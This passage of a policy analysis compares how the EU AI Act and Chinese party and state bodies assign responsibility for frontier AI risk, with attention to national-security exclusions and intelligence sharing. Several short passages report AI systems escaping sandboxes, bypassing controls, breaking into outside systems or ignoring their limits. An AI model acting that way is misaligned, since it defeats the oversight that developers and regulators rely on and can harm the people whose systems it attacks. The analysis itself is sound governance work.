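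| The ministry builds a system on the model to select military targets | No | Nobody |
| The police borrow the ministry's system to look for a suspect | Yes, to the system in police use | The police |
| The company markets a finished system to both the army and the police | Yes, but not to the army's use | The company, and the police for their use |
| The company trains a separate model for the ministry alone | Probably not | Probably nobody |

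The last case is uncertain because the exclusion's wording does not mention models. However, the general rule on member states' powers is not limited to systems, and the reasons in the recital apply equally to a model built for an army. Few companies would train a frontier model for a single ministry. They are more likely to modify a commercial model, for example by retraining it to answer questions about explosives that the public version refuses. The modified version's status would be open to argument, but the company would still have all its duties for the original.

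The ministry's secrecy could cause more trouble than the exclusion itself. Suppose the model, working as an agent on a classified network, breaks into a military hospital's computers and disrupts treatment. The public version may have the same flaw. Article 55 requires the company to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the company can report only what it knows, and the article does not require the ministry to report them. If the ministry tells the company in confidence, the company may have to choose between its duty under EU law and a national secrecy law. Either way, the AI Office might never learn of the incident, even while it supervises the model.

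### What the Court of Justice decided in 2020

A government cannot take a matter out of EU law simply by invoking national security. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, confirmed this in two judgments on 6 October 2020 (*Press Release No 123/20*, 2020). *Privacy International* concerned British rules that made telecoms companies send data about their customers' communications and locations to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net*, decided together with a Belgian case, concerned rules that made companies store such data.

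The judges held that a law that places obligations on telecoms companies falls under the EU's directive on electronic privacy, even if the law's purpose is to protect national security. They rejected several governments' argument that the directive did not apply because Article 4(2) leaves national security to them. But they left governments considerable room within EU law. A government that faces a serious present or foreseeable threat to national security can order companies to store everyone's data for a limited period, provided that a court or independent body can review the order.

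In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice of the European Union also distinguished these obligations from measures that a state carries out itself, which fall outside the directive and mainly under national law. By analogy, EU law would place few limits on an intelligence agency that ran an open-weight model on its own computers. A government would find it much harder to avoid EU law if it ordered a developer to adapt its public chatbot for surveillance.

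Plixavra Vogiatzoglou goes further in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), arguing that Article 2(3) itself conflicts with the 2020 case law because the exclusion covers private companies as well as government bodies. The 2020 judgment gives some reason to doubt this. In 2006, the Court ruled that an older data protection directive did not cover airlines' transfers of passenger data to a foreign government to combat terrorism. In 2020, it explained that the older directive had excluded security work regardless of who carried it out. Article 2(3) applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it resembles that directive more than the electronic privacy directive.

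The Court would therefore probably accept the exclusion but read "exclusively" strictly, as it has long read exceptions based on security. A system outside the AI Act may still come under data protection law, for instance if an agency uses personal data that an internet company collected.

*La Quadrature du Net* also helps determine which AI risks count as national security. The judges defined national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. They distinguished such threats from the general and permanent risk of serious crime or disturbances, which concerns public security. The AI Act includes public security in its definition of systemic risk.

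On this reading, the AI Office is responsible for the ongoing risk that a model could help any criminal attack a hospital, while national services are responsible for stopping a hostile government that is preparing such an attack. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, it is doubtful that anyone can draw this line in advance, when a company is putting a system on the market. A single discovery may also concern both the AI Office and national services. If a spy agency finds that foreign hackers rely on a particular model, it has learned about both the hackers and the model.

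### Judging weapons risks without an intelligence service

Tests can show the AI Office what information a model can provide about cyberattacks and weapons, but knowing what real attackers lack also helps in judging the danger. Advice on growing a bacterium adds little to the risk if every group that wants to use the bacterium can already grow it, but a great deal if those groups keep failing at that step. An intelligence service may know whether they can grow it, while the AI Office has to rely mainly on published science, outside experts and the company that developed the model.

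The EU's diplomatic service has an intelligence analysis centre, but it relies on what national services choose to share. The EU also started with little capacity of its own to test models. According to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos*, it favoured legal obligations for developers over an in-house team to probe models for weaknesses, like the one Britain had built at AISI. Outside help is also limited, as Christoph found that independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models are even scarcer than the AI Office's own safety staff.

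France has some of the missing expertise. In January 2025 it launched INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, led jointly by the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. The institute's four members are the national testing laboratory LNE, the cyber agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms (LNE, 2025). LNE has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, though most of that work predates today's frontier models. According to ActuIA, the institute's scope is not comparable to AISI's.

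ANSSI comes under the same defence and security secretariat. It studies how to secure AI systems, how to use them in cyber defence and how attackers use them, according to ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*. Its director general, Vincent Strubel, told French MPs in May 2026 that it is a defensive agency, not an intelligence service, and that this separation has helped it win trust (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 67* (2026)). A developer wary of Britain's NCSC because it is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency, might find ANSSI easier to work with.

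ANSSI can still learn what the intelligence services know through a group called the C4. The defence and security secretariat chairs the group, which also includes the foreign and domestic intelligence services, the military cyber command, the defence procurement agency and the foreign ministry. If ANSSI suspects that attackers are using a new model, it can ask the services there. The AI Office has no equivalent group, so it would have to persuade a national authority to ask on its behalf.

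Even ANSSI has limited resources. Strubel said it handles about 1,360 incidents a year and can carry out around 50 audits, although France has some 300 operators of vital importance and thousands of computer systems to protect. He expected AI to increase the number of attacks significantly.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is a civilian cyber agency under the interior ministry, while a separate service, the BND, handles foreign intelligence. National agencies like these already work together without going through EU institutions. Partners from Germany, Italy, Estonia, Britain, Canada and Singapore co-signed ANSSI's guidance on securing AI systems, according to Digital Watch's *France’s ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems*. That guidance is public, though, and agencies can share public advice much more easily than a secret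 finding about a particular model.

### How a secret finding can reach Brussels

The AI Act has rules for protecting secrets but none for obtaining them. *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect classified information and national security interests. Stricter rules apply to some high-risk systems that police, border and asylum authorities use. If disclosing confidential information about such a system would endanger security, anyone planning to disclose it must first consult the national authority that supplied the information and the body using the system. If police or border authorities developed the system themselves, its technical documents must stay on their premises, and only inspectors with security clearance may see them.

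Article 78 also preserves the right of the Commission and national authorities to exchange information and circulate warnings. However, most of these authorities are market regulators, and the article does not require intelligence services to tell them anything. A French intelligence agency that discovered a dangerous capability in an American model could inform the prime minister, the developer and France's closest allies without telling the AI Office.

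If an intelligence service did send the Commission information, the Commission might struggle to use it. The Commission normally has to give a company its reasons before ordering changes to a model. In *ZZ*, a 2013 case about a man whom Britain had refused to admit on security grounds, the Court of Justice held that Britain had to tell him at least the essence of those grounds. A company facing a recall would probably demand the same, and even the essence of an intelligence report can reveal a source.

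A service could get around this by passing on a lead instead of evidence. It might advise the AI Office to test a model on a particular kind of industrial control system, without saying why. If the Office's own evaluation found the weakness, the Commission could show the result to the company and defend it in court. The source would be safer, since the evidence would come from a test that others could repeat. But this works only if the service knows whom to call, trusts that person with the lead and believes the Office can run the test.

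### ENISA and the action plan of July 2026

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is the obvious partner for the AI Office on cyber risks, but neither body is an intelligence service. ENISA also lacked access to the most relevant models at first. When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026, it limited access to about 40 organisations, almost all of them American, according to a parliamentary question by the French MP Patricia Lemoine (Assemblée nationale's *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*). ENISA was testing a later version by September, but its access still depended on Anthropic.

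Member states pressed the Commission to respond to Mythos, and temporary American export controls added to the urgency, as Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges* recounts. The result was the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 7 July. It complains that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine whether Europeans can use the most capable models. The plan has three measures that bear directly on testing and access:

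- In 2027, an EU evaluation capacity for AI models, which must cover cybersecurity and would give companies and the AI Office a European choice of outside evaluator.
- By the end of 2026, guidance on how developers should give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber skills, including what to do if a company or foreign government withdraws that access.
- Also by the end of 2026, a secure platform run by ENISA and the Commission's research centre, on which public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can try out AI for cyber defence.

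The evaluation capacity would help the AI Office the most. The Commission wants this capacity to draw on member states' expertise and to produce early warnings about other dangers, including in biotechnology. It could give specialists at ANSSI or the BSI a regular way to contribute to tests without handing over intelligence. But it will start no earlier than 2027, and developers have been releasing new frontier models every few months.

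The access guidance will create no new obligations for developers. The testing platform is meant to assess whether AI can help defenders, not whether a model complies with the AI Act. Participants must arrange their own access to the models and pay their own costs, which favours organisations that already have access and money. ENISA will collect the results, so it may still notice dangerous behaviour that the AI Office should know about.

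The plan also shows how much the EU depends on Britain for knowledge of frontier models. The European Commission cites AISI's research on how quickly models' cyber skills are growing, and describes an international network that AISI coordinates as an important place to develop common testing methods.

### Sovereignty and a shared threat

It makes sense to leave national security to governments because they command the armed forces and intelligence services, and answer to national parliaments when those forces or services fail. An army also needs to be able to change or switch off an AI system during an operation without consulting a regulator.

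Member states have practical as well as principled reasons to keep intelligence secret. Allies usually share intelligence on the condition that the recipient does not pass it on, so a French intelligence service could not forward an American report to the AI Office without permission. If allies expected EU institutions to leak, they might share less with France or Germany, which would leave both national governments and the EU knowing less about the threat.

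These arguments justify keeping military and intelligence systems outside the Act, but they are much weaker reasons for a government to withhold what it learns about a model sold to the public. A flaw in such a model is present in every member state where the model is used. Strubel warned that if organisations adopt the same models on a large scale, they may create a "monoculture" in which one weakness affects many of them at once. No national service has a full view of that danger, because each mainly watches its own country's networks.

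Each of the 27 member states therefore owns part of a shared risk. One government may hear that a terrorist group is using a chatbot to plan a chemical attack but have no laboratory that can test the model, while another may have the laboratory but no reason to test it. The AI Office could order an evaluation if it knew what to test for. Article 2(3) does not forbid the governments to pool their knowledge, but nobody has a duty to make sure they do.

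Critics such as ECNL also fear that governments will stretch the exclusion to cover ordinary policing or border control, where the Act should protect people's rights. Verfassungsblog's article cites the Pegasus spyware scandal, in which governments invoked national security to avoid EU scrutiny. Companies may restrain this somewhat, since any system they want to sell to both the army and the police has to comply with the Act. This danger of abuse matters less for frontier models, because the AI Office continues to supervise them even when armies use them.

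Member states could share more information with the AI Office without changing the treaty. Each could name a contact in its security services who is allowed to send the Office leads, and some of the Office's staff could obtain clearance to receive them. Strubel wants more collective action at European level, as long as governments keep their sovereign powers.

The July plan includes a step in this direction, a working group of the Commission, member states, ENISA and the European Defence Agency. But the group deals with the security of frontier models in defence and other critical systems with both civilian and military uses, so a warning that terrorists are misusing a public chatbot would not clearly fall within its remit.

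## How China divides AI risk among party bodies and ministries

In China, the Communist Party sets the direction of AI policy, and ministries write and enforce the rules. The party has spread the work on frontier AI risk among at least seven bodies. It could put all of it under one, because China has no equivalent of the EU treaty's boundary between national security and market regulation.

### Party direction and state execution

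A party commission is a committee of senior leaders that sets policy for a broad field, with a permanent office to do its daily work. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission covers the internet. Xi Jinping used to chair it, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now does, according to *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the bureaucracy by Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy. The CAC is this commission's office, so the same organisation serves party leaders and regulates companies for the state. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department.

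The CAC signs some documents under its party name and others under its state name. In December 2025 it and seven other bodies issued a policy on AI in manufacturing, which it signed as the party commission's office, according to a translation by CSET (2026), an American research centre. In October 2025 it used its state name for guidance on how government bodies should use AI models (CSET, *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, 2026). The difference hardly matters to companies, because they deal with the same officials either way.

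Ordinary ministries also answer to the party, through reporting chains or through party committees inside them. Sheehan finds that top leaders give direction and approval but rarely work on the details of regulation. Almost all of China's AI rules come from the ministries, the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is the planning agency. Despite its name, the NDRC is part of the government, not a party commission.

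The policy on AI agents followed the usual sequence. In April 2025 the Politburo, a group of about two dozen party leaders, held its first meeting devoted to AI since 2018, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. At the meeting, Xi called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. That August, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy. In May 2026 three agencies published detailed opinions on agents, and the CAC cited both Xi's remarks and the AI+ plan when explaining the opinions.

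### What each body can do

The CAC has the most direct power over public AI services. According to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' overview, it has led the drafting of most of China's AI rules, starting with those on recommendation algorithms in 2022, and it runs the registration and security assessment systems. In April 2026 it began a national campaign against services that were unregistered, reviewed their content poorly or failed to label AI-generated material. In June it opened a platform where the public can report violations.

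The CAC was originally concerned with political content. Sheehan writes that the agency created mandatory testing mainly to stop AI from undermining China's existing controls on what people can read online. Over the past two years or so, it has also begun to address psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of agents.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the use of AI in manufacturing and telecoms. It also co-signs the CAC's regulations and does much of the technical work behind them, including on standards. Its own main instrument for AI risk is a set of trial measures on ethics review, issued with other bodies, which took effect in March 2026. Under these measures, an organisation's own ethics committee reviews most of its AI work, but outside experts may also have to review some high-risk projects. Examples include systems that can influence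 people's behaviour, models with a large effect on public opinion, and highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings.

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) used to lead much of this work. It was probably the main author of China's 2017 national AI plan, its expert committees published ethical principles for AI, and it pushed for mandatory ethics reviews. In 2023 the party revived the Central Science and Technology Commission and gave it the ministry's overall control of science policy. MOST became the commission's office, much as the CAC serves the cyberspace commission. It also gave up some lesser responsibilities, such as agricultural research. MIIT took the lead when the government turned the plans for AI ethics reviews into a regulation.

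MOST therefore lost much of its role in regulating AI but moved closer to the leadership. Ding Xuexiang, who chairs the new commission, sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. The ministry now funds major research projects and advises the leadership on science. It is well placed to warn leaders about where AI is heading, but Sheehan describes its role in domestic regulation as largely indirect.

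The NDRC has gained the most influence. It plans the economy and had little to do with AI policy until ChatGPT's release showed how far China was behind the United States. Sheehan writes that the leadership then asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, without announcing this publicly. He has heard, but could not confirm, that one of its vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has been the second body listed on important regulations, and it also leads the AI+ plan.

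An office in the NDRC reviews foreign investment, which is one of the state's firmest powers over AI companies. In April 2026 the office blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. This power, like the British one that the Cabinet Office gave up in July, does not make a company's products safer.

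The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, investigates AI-enabled fraud, deepfakes and cybercrime, and regulates network security through its "graded protection" system. The Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, takes part in tests related to cyber vulnerabilities. In September 2026, its minister published an essay on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

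The foreign ministry represents China in international talks on AI and coordinates its own work through its arms control department. The Asia Society finds that the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct bodies such as the CAC or the NDRC. The ministry could therefore agree with another government to test models for a particular danger, but it would need those bodies to make Chinese companies run the tests.

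### One chatbot's route to the public

Suppose a Shanghai company has trained its own language model. It wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot with a companion mode, in which it acts as a friend, and later to sell hospitals an agent that helps plan treatment.

| Stage | Who carries out or supervises the check | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | The company's committee, sometimes with outside experts | Bias, influence on behaviour, human control of highly autonomous systems |
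| Algorithm registration | CAC | Transparency, content management, data security |
| Generative AI registration and security assessment | CAC | Training data, unlawful or discriminatory content, personal information, protection of minors |
| Labelling | CAC and the platforms that distribute the content | Visible labels and hidden markers in files |
| Extra assessment for the companion mode | CAC | Emotional dependence, manipulation, protection of minors |
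| Approval of the hospital agent (planned) | CAC and health regulators | Whether hospitals may use it for this purpose, registration, testing |

The generative AI rules do not apply while the company is only training and testing the model, because they exclude research and development that the public cannot use. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for testing. If the model escaped from the company's test computers at this stage, the CAC would not yet have assessed it under the generative AI rules. The ethics review can cover this stage, but the company's own committee would normally carry it out.

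Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must register with the CAC, and a chatbot for the general public would almost certainly qualify. The company would have to register its algorithm and complete the security assessment before launch. It would also have to show that it had lawful training data, ways to prevent prohibited content and a complaints procedure.

The companion mode comes under separate rules that took effect in July 2026. According to a commentary from the University of Cologne, the company must carry out a security assessment covering eight areas when it launches the service, and again after a major technical change or once the service has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must also send a reminder to people who have used the service for more than two hours without a break. Repeat assessments would suit frontier models too, since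 an update can give a model abilities it lacked at launch.

These checks largely omit catastrophic risk. Their published requirements include no specific test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, or whether it could evade its developer's control. The ethics review comes closest because it covers highly autonomous systems where safety is critical. But it selects them partly by where people will use them, so it could miss a general-purpose chatbot that can provide dangerous information about biology.

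The CAC could probably add such tests without changing the name or basic purpose of its security assessment. CSET's translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* explains that the Chinese word *anquan* means protection from both accidents and attack, so the assessment's scope depends on which dangers officials choose to include.

After the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese regulators still focused on information security and content, not on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. They had heard much the same from people close to the regulators. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models that month, which addresses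 data leaks and false answers, among other problems.

There were signs of change by September. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that the country's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to AI's role in biological risks. A national standards committee also published a third version of its AI safety framework. Neither step sets a condition for launching a service, and there is no public evidence that the CAC has refused to register a model because of a catastrophic risk.

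Some companies have begun to make these checks themselves. In December 2026 MiniMax reported that its new M4 model could break modern encryption schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken. It could also escape from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and attack the company's own systems. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public version and offered them only to selected Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek had published its own policy on systemic risks the week before.

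Ma describes these as the companies' own measures, though officials may have encouraged them in private. MiniMax seems to have acted responsibly, but a government would want to examine a model like M4 for itself. A competitor that found the same abilities in its own model might release them in full and still meet the CAC's published requirements on content, data and labelling.

### Shared ownership of AI agents

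The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued their opinions on AI agents on 8 May 2026. These are instructions to officials and guidance for industry, not a regulation with penalties. The opinions, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, describe agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act by themselves. They divide agents' decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those an agent may make alone. Users must keep the final say over what an agent does.

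The opinions also divide responsibility according to how people use an agent. For entertainment or office work, companies mainly assess themselves, and online platforms and industry associations supervise them. In sensitive fields, the CAC and the relevant sector's regulator are to decide together what agents may do. They can require registration, testing and product recalls.

This is sensible, because a health regulator knows more than the CAC about hospitals but less about online services. Problems arise when the two disagree. For example, the opinions encourage the use of agents to help run the electricity grid. The CAC and the energy regulator, which comes under the NDRC, would have to decide together whether to allow such an agent. If tests then showed that it sometimes ignored its limits, the opinions would permit a recall but do not specify which regulator would order it.

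The final passage makes the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly responsible for implementing the opinions. They are to "form a coordinated working mechanism" with other authorities, but the text names no leader and gives no procedure for settling disputes. The CAC probably has the main role, since it is listed first and one of its officials answered journalists' questions about the document. That gives it some informal authority, which may be enough for routine matters.

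The three bodies also have to promote the technology they supervise. The State Council wants more than 70% of the market to adopt new AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and the opinions list 19 areas of use, from farming to the courts. An official who delays a risky agent therefore makes a government target harder to meet. Britain and the EU have the same conflict between safety and growth, but neither has given the bodies responsible for frontier AI such an ambitious numerical target.

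The opinions mention loss of control alongside privacy leaks, tampering and other security problems. They call for research on testing agents' security and for tools to detect and block abnormal behaviour. Geopolitechs notes that catastrophic risk is not central to the document, and that many Chinese experts consider such risk overstated. These experts argue that people can always limit an agent's computing power, spending and permissions, or switch it off.

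That argument looks weaker than it did in May. OpenAI's model bypassed its controls before it broke into Hugging Face, and MiniMax has since found that its own M4 could escape from a sandbox. Limits on permissions are still useful, but regulators need to test whether a capable agent can get around them.

### The amended Cybersecurity Law and the missing AI law

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, and the changes took effect in January 2026. The new Article 20 requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethical rules, risk prevention and security supervision. The Legal 500 points out that Article 20 creates no detailed duties for companies but gives later AI rules a firmer basis in legislation. Because Article 20 assigns the task to "the state", it does not specify which ministry should lead.

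A general AI law could do that. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards one, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). The national legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans, and China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported in July that China intended to speed up. But the government has not published a draft. In November, the legislature's Standing Committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). At the same session it ratified an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body based in Shanghai.

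Chinese scholars have written drafts of their own. One group, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a dedicated AI regulator, special duties for foundation model developers and licences for high-risk activities. Another, at the China University of Political Science and Law, prefers a risk-based approach with stricter governance of advanced systems. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reported a third draft from scholars at Nanjing University. The first proposal would assign ownership of frontier risk most clearly, but it would require the CAC and MIIT to give up some authority, which may be one reason the government has been slow to adopt the idea.

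The lack of a general AI law has let the CAC write rules for deepfakes, chatbots and AI companions as each became popular, while the EU had to amend a single large law. This method works less well for a model that can do many things, because each set of rules covers only one kind of service.

Courts are meanwhile working out when companies must pay for harm. In an opinion from autumn 2026, the Supreme People's Court said that a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. According to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026), the official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. This gives companies a reason to test their agents properly, but it doesn't settle which ministry is responsible for identifying the danger.

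### Can the party settle what ministries cannot?

The party's greatest advantage is that it can overrule any ministry and move powers between ministries without waiting for a new law, as it has done repeatedly. In 2023 China created a National Data Administration under the NDRC to encourage the use of data. The new agency took some authority from the CAC, which had given priority to regulating data. Its first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise. If the leadership had not intervened, the two bodies might have argued over data for years.

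Export controls may be a more recent example. In July 2026 officials were considering restrictions on overseas access to China's most advanced models, while the heads of leading laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that they felt no pressure to stop publishing open-weight models. By the end of October, China had new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI believes do not mean the end of open-weight releases. Trade, industry and security officials all have an interest in the issue, and someone reconciled those interests within a few months, but who did so is not public. One successful compromise is also limited evidence about how well the whole system works.

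Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, argues that China is deliberately building a network of specialised institutions to share AI safety work, as it has for semiconductors and biotechnology, and that foreigners may have been wrong to look for a single Chinese AI safety institute. He also found little public evidence that the network's most capable laboratory can demand access to other companies' models before release. Even if specialists share the technical work, some body must be able to use their findings.

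The Asia Society describes Chinese AI governance as "fragmented by design", with agencies that check one another and none clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risk. Xi has also divided responsibility for AI among the leaders above these agencies. Cai Qi oversees the CAC, Ding Xuexiang is responsible for science and economic planning, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees industry and MIIT. Another vice premier, He Lifeng, still has influence inside the NDRC, which one of his protégés runs.

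This arrangement limits what a party commission can do. For example, the CAC might want to delay a powerful model because it could help people make biological weapons, while MIIT and the NDRC want manufacturers to have it quickly. The cyberspace commission could support the CAC, but the other two bodies would have their own patrons among the leaders. The dispute might have to go to the Politburo Standing Committee or to Xi, which would be a slow way to decide on a single model due for release within days.

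Sheehan is more hopeful about the CAC. He considers it the best Chinese counterpart for talks on mandatory testing, and expects a new AI safety group under its standards committee to become important in how China handles frontier risks. The CAC's connection to Cai Qi gives it what he calls "a quite direct line to real power". He also describes the CAC as focused on ideology and domestic affairs. He cautions that much of what outsiders believe about rivalries between Chinese agencies is informed speculation.

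Sheehan describes where the CAC may be heading, while the Asia Society describes what exists now, so both can be right. The party has shown that it can settle disputes about data, exports and the balance between growth and control. But it has not publicly given any body the lead on catastrophic risk, and the NDRC's coordinating role is a poor substitute because nobody outside the government can tell what it includes or who is accountable for it.

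The Cyberspace Administration of China is the most likely candidate to own frontier AI risk, because it can already delay the launch of a public service and could add tests for weapons knowledge and loss of control to its assessment without waiting for an AI law. It would need help from scientists, since it has much more experience judging what a chatbot writes than what a model can do. It would still not see models that companies keep for their own use unless the government extended registration to them.

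## AI safety in China's national security doctrine since the 2024 Third Plenum

China treats AI risk as a matter of national security, which the Communist Party's top leaders direct. In July 2024, at the third full meeting of its five-year term (the Third Plenum), the party's Central Committee promised to set up oversight of AI safety. Leaders have raised the subject several times since but have not publicly named a body to oversee AI safety.

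### A concept that covers almost everything

Xi Jinping introduced the "comprehensive national security concept" on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission. Official translators usually call it a "holistic" view or approach. In his speech, published in English as *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), he listed 11 fields of security: political, homeland, military, economic, cultural, social, science and technology, information, ecological, resource and nuclear.

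Xi also ranked the types of security, with the people's security as the "ultimate goal", political security as the "fundamental task" and economic security as the foundation. Political security chiefly means keeping the Communist Party in power. The party maintains that the people's safety depends on its rule, so in practice political security comes first.

China's list of forms of national security has grown since 2014. The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens counts at least 16 in the German Marshall Fund's *China's Concept of National Security under Xi Jinping*, including cyber, biological, space, polar and deep-sea security. She does not list AI separately, but cyber, biological and technological security together cover most of the dangers of a frontier model. By June 2026, the essay *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, was calling AI a key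 variable in national security.

China defines national security so broadly that officials rarely need to ask whether a problem belongs to it, whereas EU officials have to ask this before they know who may deal with the problem. In China, a chatbot that criticises the party, an AI-assisted attack on a power station and an agent that escapes its developer are all security problems, and party leaders can intervene in any of them. They still have to decide which problems should get scarce staff and attention, and Xi's order of priorities favours dealing with the chatbot.

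### The Central National Security Commission

In November 2013, the Central Committee decided to create the National Security Commission. Xi chaired its first meeting, with Premier Li Keqiang and the head of the legislature, Zhang Dejiang, as his deputies, according to Chinascope's *Outlook on National Security Commission's First Meeting*. Jin (2015), a Chinese scholar of international relations, lists its main tasks as developing security law, setting principles and policies, drawing up and carrying out strategies, and resolving major security problems.

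Xi wanted the commission to build a security system that was "centralized, integrated, highly efficient, and authoritative". Four years later, in *Ensure Absolute Party Leadership over National Security*, he credited the commission with upholding the party's overall leadership and asked for that leadership to be strengthened further. These are the tasks of a body that decides and coordinates, and nothing in them suggests that it has scientists on staff who can test AI models.

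Little is public about the commission's role in AI. In May 2023, state media reported that it had called for better security governance of online data and AI, but there is no public record of it ruling on a particular model or incident. In an early study, Lampton, an American specialist in Chinese politics, called the commission "a work in progress" and found many uncertainties about how it operated. Outsiders still face similar uncertainty about its work on AI.

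### What the Third Plenum promised

In the official English text of the CCP Central Committee's *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), the party promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The promise takes up half a sentence in a plan of 60 numbered items, and the other half is about strengthening cybersecurity.

The sentence is in item 51, in the decision's section on modernising China's national security system. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, notes that the equivalent decision of 2013 had no section on national security. Item 51 also covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biological dangers. The Central Committee dealt with generative AI in item 40, which is in the section on culture and also covers the management of online public opinion.

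This suggests that leaders see what chatbots tell people as part of managing the internet, and see harm to the public as a separate problem, which they group with floods, factory explosions and contaminated medicine. A frontier model that helps someone make a pathogen fits well in the second group. Still, the placement of half a sentence is modest evidence, since the drafters had to put it somewhere and next to cybersecurity was an obvious place.

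Item 51 addresses responsibility more directly for other risks than for AI. For workplace accidents, the Central Committee wanted better investigations to determine who was liable. For food and drugs, it wanted to refine an existing "responsibility system". AI had no such system, so the party promised to create oversight without saying who would carry it out or answer for failures. Item 60 requires officials to "designate competent departments for implementing each reform initiative". The party has not announced one for AI safety, though it gave itself until 2029 to complete the decision's reforms.

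According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, many foreign observers expected the promise to produce a Chinese AI safety institute that would test frontier models. In February 2025, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions. At first it mainly represented China in international discussions rather than overseeing Chinese developers.

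### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* covers protection from both accidents and attack, so the official translators of the plenum decision had to choose between "safety" and "security" each time it appeared.

| Chinese term | Official English in the decision |
|---|---|
| *guojia anquan* | national security |
| *gonggong anquan* | public security |
| *shipin yaopin anquan* | food and drug safety |
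| *shengwu anquan* | biosafety and biosecurity |
| *wangluo anquan* | cybersecurity |
| *rengong zhineng anquan* | the safety of artificial intelligence |

For biological dangers they used both words, because a pathogen can leak from a laboratory or come from an attacker. The same is true of AI, but there they chose only "safety". An English reader may therefore picture engineers testing a model for dangerous faults. If the translators had written "AI security oversight systems", the same reader might have pictured police and censors. The Chinese text allows both readings. ("Public security" is misleading in another way, since it is also the usual English name for the police, who have a different name in Chinese, *gong'an*.)

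Translation can make policy appear to change when it has not. In 2018, Xi said that AI should be *anquan*, reliable and controllable, which DigiChina, a translation and analysis project at Stanford University, rendered as "secure, reliable, and controllable". He used the same phrase in 2025, but CSET translated *anquan* as "safety". Someone reading only the English versions could conclude that Xi had shifted from security to safety. Some translators use both words, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The double translation suits that report's four authors, whose affiliations included both the industry ministry and the police ministry.

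The ambiguity helps Chinese officials who worry about catastrophic risk, because they can work on that risk under a heading that leaders already support. Officials who care mainly about political content can use the same heading, and both groups can claim to be carrying out the plenum's decision.

### What leaders have added since 2024

In September 2024 a standards committee under the CAC, rather than the leadership, issued the first detailed document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework warned that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. China Media Project (2024), which studies Chinese political language, noted that this warning came at the end of a long list of more familiar risks, such as crime, false information and leaks of state secrets. The framework was guidance and had no legal force.

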